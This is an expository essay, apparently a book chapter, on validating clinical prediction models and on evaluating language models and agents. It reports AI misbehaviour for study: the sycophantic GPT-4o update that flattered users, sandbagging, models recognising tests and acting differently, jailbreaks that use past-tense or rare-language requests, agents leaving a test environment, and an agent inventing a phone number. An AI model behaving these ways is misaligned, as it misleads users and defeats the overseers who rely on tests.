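Researchers have traditionally checked a model by external validation, a test at a hospital that did not help develop it. One proposal would replace this single test with recurring local validation, in which every hospital tests the model on its own patients before using it and again at intervals. *From bedside to bench* (2026) supports repeated testing, arguing that no tool is ever fully validated while patients and care keep changing. The first test can be a silent trial, in which the model scores current patients but staff do not see the scores, so the predictions cannot affect the outcomes.

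The sepsis results support local testing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites published studies in which the original model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so a good result at one hospital was little assurance of a good result at the next. A model can also perform well in a new health system. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a sepsis model from Duke University's health system on 205,005 visits to another system's emergency departments, and its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960.

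Small hospitals have trouble monitoring a model partly because they lack money and staff. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) reports that many health systems lack the infrastructure and expertise to monitor models routinely. Small hospitals also have too few patients to measure a model's performance precisely. A hospital with 3,000 visits a year, 3% of them involving sepsis, would have 90 cases after a year, enough to estimate the share that a model catches to within about 10 percentage points. After three months it would have about 22 cases and a margin of about 20 points, so it could easily miss a fall from 60% to 45%. Michigan had 1,345 cases in four months, which gives a margin of less than 3 points. Extra funding would not give the small hospital more cases. Pooling results with similar hospitals would, but the average might hide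 a fault that affects only one of them.

Paragon Health Institute proposes tests in which the manufacturer would not see patients' data and the hospital would not see the program's code. The intervals between tests would grow longer as long as a device's results stayed stable. The longer intervals would save work on models that rarely change, but a stable history is weak evidence against a sudden shift. The veterans' model's scores showed no significant drift from 2016 to 2018, so its tests would have become less frequent just before its precision fell.

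External validation should continue alongside local checks, especially for small hospitals. If a model has failed at several large hospitals, a small one can reject it without running its own trial. If the model has done well, the small hospital still needs to set its own alert threshold and check that its software supplies the right inputs, but these steps require far fewer patients than estimating accuracy precisely. It can then watch the alert rate every week and review outcomes once a year, and a vendor or larger hospital can do the analysis. An annual review would miss some moderate declines in performance, so staff also need an easy way to report alerts that make no sense, and someone needs the authority to switch the model off.

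## The record of language models and agents

A sepsis model predicts one outcome for each patient, and the hospital can usually check later whether the prediction was right. People can ask a general-purpose language model anything, and nobody records a correct answer to most of what they ask. The language model's developers therefore have far more conditions to test and much less feedback about which answers were wrong.

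### Open-ended requests, tools and other agents

A car's operational design domain can list roads and weather, but a similar list for a chatbot would have to cover everything a person might type. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the underlying model's capabilities also depend on the wording of the prompt, the tools it has and the software connected to it. The same model could draft replies for one company and send money through a payment system for another. If the payment system is newer than the model, the developer cannot have tested the two together before releasing the model.

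Many language models now work as agents, which plan a step, carry it out with a tool, observe the result and plan again. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that early errors in a long plan compound over every later step. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will complete about 90% of 10-step tasks but only about 13% of 200-step tasks. Each action also changes the conditions for the next one, so an agent that deletes the wrong file may continue in a situation that no test covered.

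Agents also deal with other organisations' agents. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls apply. Ten companies whose agents all trade with each other form 45 pairs, and any company can change its agent without telling the others.

The topics users ask about and the kinds of help they want can also change. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, touched on politics, and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting. If a chatbot is worse at such questions than at others, its overall error rate rises that day, even though the model is the same. Most users wanted facts, but requests for help deciding how to vote were far more common when the vote concerned a judge or a ballot measure.

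### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it performs in the real world, and attributes the gap to three limits of current testing.

Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model may find the right answer by a shortcut that would not work if it had to write the answer itself. Outsiders often cannot check for such problems because the data and scoring procedures are not public. In experiments, researchers have also observed models doing worse in a test than they do elsewhere, which is called sandbagging.

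Benchmark scores also do not reliably predict behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models further trained to sound warm. The training raised the models' rate of errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, by 10 to 30 percentage points, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In another study, medical models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The first study is better evidence, because even an excellent model would give some bad answers in 300,000 interactions.

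Nobody can anticipate every way a model might fail. Researchers got past models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense, and others did so by using languages uncommon in the training data. Testers can add such variations to their tests once they know about them, but they then have to think of the next one. Forecasts of rare replies, such as those of Jones and colleagues, help only with the kinds of prompt that testers have already included.

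### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model please users too much, by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for replies like those that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

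Before release, the new version generally did well on offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and measuring their ratings and usage, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch because users had responded well.

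A larger A/B test would probably not have helped OpenAI. It would have measured more precisely whether people liked the replies, but flattery can make people like a reply more.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions that accompany every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, so if one in 10,000 had acted on bad advice, 50,000 people would have done so.

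OpenAI wrote that people had also begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. Flattery can do far more harm when someone asks whether to stop taking a medicine than when they want a recipe, so a fault that testers could once have treated as a matter of style had become a safety problem.

### Level on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into a single index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index with roughly equal scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results for these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

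*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test whose tasks include graphic design and planning research projects. A model has to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would. Benchmarks mostly leave out such work because it is hard to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on benchmarks.

An index can also hide differences between the benchmarks it combines. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that this earlier OpenAI model set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. An overall score is an average over tasks that somebody chose, so it predicts a model's usefulness to a particular company only to the extent that those tasks resemble the company's work.

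The 17-point gap also calls for some caution because the October round of the test had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The gap could come from two tasks that one model did almost perfectly and the other almost completely failed. Another test based on professional work had a different winner. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. Both rankings could be right, since research planning and chip design are different jobs. A company choosing between the models would learn more from trying both on 20 of its own tasks than from either average.

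Scores on realistic work are also rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index was released. The newer models also had better supporting software, so the increase does not come from the models alone.

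### Wrong answers about voting

Voting rules differ between states and change between elections, so a chatbot has to find the current rule for the right place. Hu and colleagues studied this kind of problem with fast-changing facts. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had researchers test seven AI services before the 2026 midterms. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

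Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If each service answered the same number of these questions, the other four services averaged about 7%. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. The services gave no usable answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

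Anthropic disputed whether the test represented real use. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that part of the test used the company's developer interface, through which other programs send questions to Claude. Anthropic said some of its safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the website.

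Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a website chatbot combines a model with instructions, search tools and notices, and testing the model without them tests a different system. Separate error rates for the website and the developer interface, measured with the same questions on the same day, would show how much this mattered. But people also use the model through apps built on the developer interface, and safeguards that work only on Anthropic's own site would not help a voter who asks such an app about a deadline.

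The wording of the questions may also have affected the results. The researchers took the questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which come from real searches. People may give a chatbot more detail than a search engine, such as their address and whether they have moved, and that could make its answers better or worse. An earlier study, which Nix (2026) covers in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, found that nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated. That study also counted incomplete answers, so the lower figure in October does not show that chatbots had improved.

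### When a model recognises a test

A model may recognise that it is in a test, for instance because the scenario is too neat or the names are obviously invented. This ability is called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 10% of the cases it treats as real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 2%. If its successor recognises 95%, they will measure 0.5%. The successor would look four times as safe but behave just as badly in use.

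More prompts of the same kind would not correct the error. The signs of a test are an input feature that affects the model's behaviour and is common in testing but rare in deployment, which makes this a case of distribution shift. The spam filter had a similar problem, because no number of emails from the old office could show what links meant in the new one.

A model may recognise a test without behaving differently, and a model that behaves well in both tests and deployment is safe even if it can easily tell them apart. Testers can look for a difference in behaviour by running the same task with and without the signs that it is a test. But they can remove only the signs they know about, and the model may be using others.

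### Conditions that are too dangerous to test

Suppose an operator wants to know whether an agent would misuse control of a power grid. If the agent has no real control during the test, it may detect this and behave differently, so good behaviour is weak evidence. If it does have real control, a failure could black out a city. Making the test more realistic therefore increases the risk of causing the harm it was meant to prevent. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues write that checking for some dangerous capabilities might require prompting a model to do dangerous things, such as certain weapons development tasks.

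Most failures can be tested for safely. For example, nobody is harmed if a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline in a test. Even dangerous conditions often have a safe substitute. Engineers can test an aircraft's collision protection by programming in an imaginary floor at a safe height, because the aircraft pulls up in the same way whether or not the ground is real. Such substitutes can fail for language models, because their behaviour may depend on whether the danger is real.

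One response is to extend an agent's authority gradually. An operator could first let it read the grid's data, then let it make small changes that engineers can reverse, and give it more authority only after a good record. By the rule of three, 1,000 independent actions without a failure would support a failure rate below 0.3% at that level of authority. The operator would have to assume that the rate stays the same at the next level. That assumption is reasonable for carelessness, which should show up in small tasks too. But every increase in authority lets the agent do something new, and the assumption is much weaker for faults that appear only when it can.

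A simulation that the model cannot distinguish from the real grid could reveal the model's failures harmlessly, but only if it stayed sealed, and it would still contain only what its builders put into it. Testing can also create conditions that nobody foresaw. In a July 2026 evaluation, AI agents left their test environment, as the evaluator METR reported in August.

Researchers could also look for evidence inside the model. If they could identify the computation that would lead to a harmful action, they would not have to provoke the action, and the model's ability to recognise a test would matter less. Bengio and colleagues judge the present methods unreliable. The methods depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly, so for now they can supplement behavioural tests but not replace them.

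All three replies reduce the uncertainty, and they work better together because a fault that a simulation misses may still appear while the agent has little authority. If the harm would be irreversible, though, the operator will still have to decide under some uncertainty. The operator can then withhold the dangerous authority, but this also gives up whatever good the agent would have done with it.

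### Tests based on real traffic

Developers can test a new model by having it answer a sample of past requests from real conversations and comparing its answers with the old model's. These requests occur in realistic proportions and contain few signs of an artificial test. Outsiders rarely have access to them, which is one reason to use substitutes such as autocomplete suggestions.

This method works best for single questions. In a longer conversation, the user's second message responds to the old model's first reply, so it may not make sense after a different reply. Past requests also don't cover events that happened after they were collected. An A/B test avoids both problems by using live users, but the GPT-4o update shows that such a test can still miss a problem that its metrics don't measure.

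### Open-world evaluations

In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an agent one long, messy task, usually in the real world, and read the record of what it did instead of computing a score. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can overstate ability because any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for. Benchmarks can also understate ability, because a capable agent may fail over something incidental, such as a test that blocks automated visitors to a website.

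To try out the method, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which included publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting the app through review. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention when it lost track of where some login details were stored. The trial cost about $1,000. Development accounted for $25 of that, and almost all the rest was spent on having the agent repeatedly check whether Apple had finished its review.

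The record also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A benchmark that checked only whether the app was published would have counted this run as a complete success.

The trial is good evidence that an agent can publish an app, and it gave Apple an early warning that automated submissions may arrive in large numbers. It is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. By the usual 5% standard, one success in a single attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such trials are hard to repeat and cannot rank models reliably. People who read the record of a trial can also miss things, because a long run can produce hundreds of millions of tokens (pieces of words).

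### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small share of users and extends it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. One percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 was 5 million people. If each had one conversation and nobody found a serious failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in 1.7 million. No test before release is nearly that large. But the figure covers only failures that somebody notices, and only the kinds of request that people made that week.

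OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in stages, first to the users in the A/B test and then to everyone over two days. The test measurements favoured the new model, so OpenAI continued the release. Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, add tests for sycophancy, and in some cases let volunteers try a model earlier and comment on it. Volunteers can describe faults that no measurement covers, as the expert testers did, but they may not include the people most at risk from flattery.

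Monitoring after release worked better in this case. Within about two days, OpenAI detected a problem its earlier tests had missed, and it had a working older version to return to. A fault that develops over months, or that users enjoy, would be harder to notice. Bengio and colleagues are cautious about repairs after release in general, because such repairs disrupt the services that depend on a model and current measures have limited effect.

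Rollback also depends on who controls the model and what it has done. A company can replace a chatbot on its own servers in a day, but it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded. If an agent has already sent a payment, restoring an older version does not recover the money.
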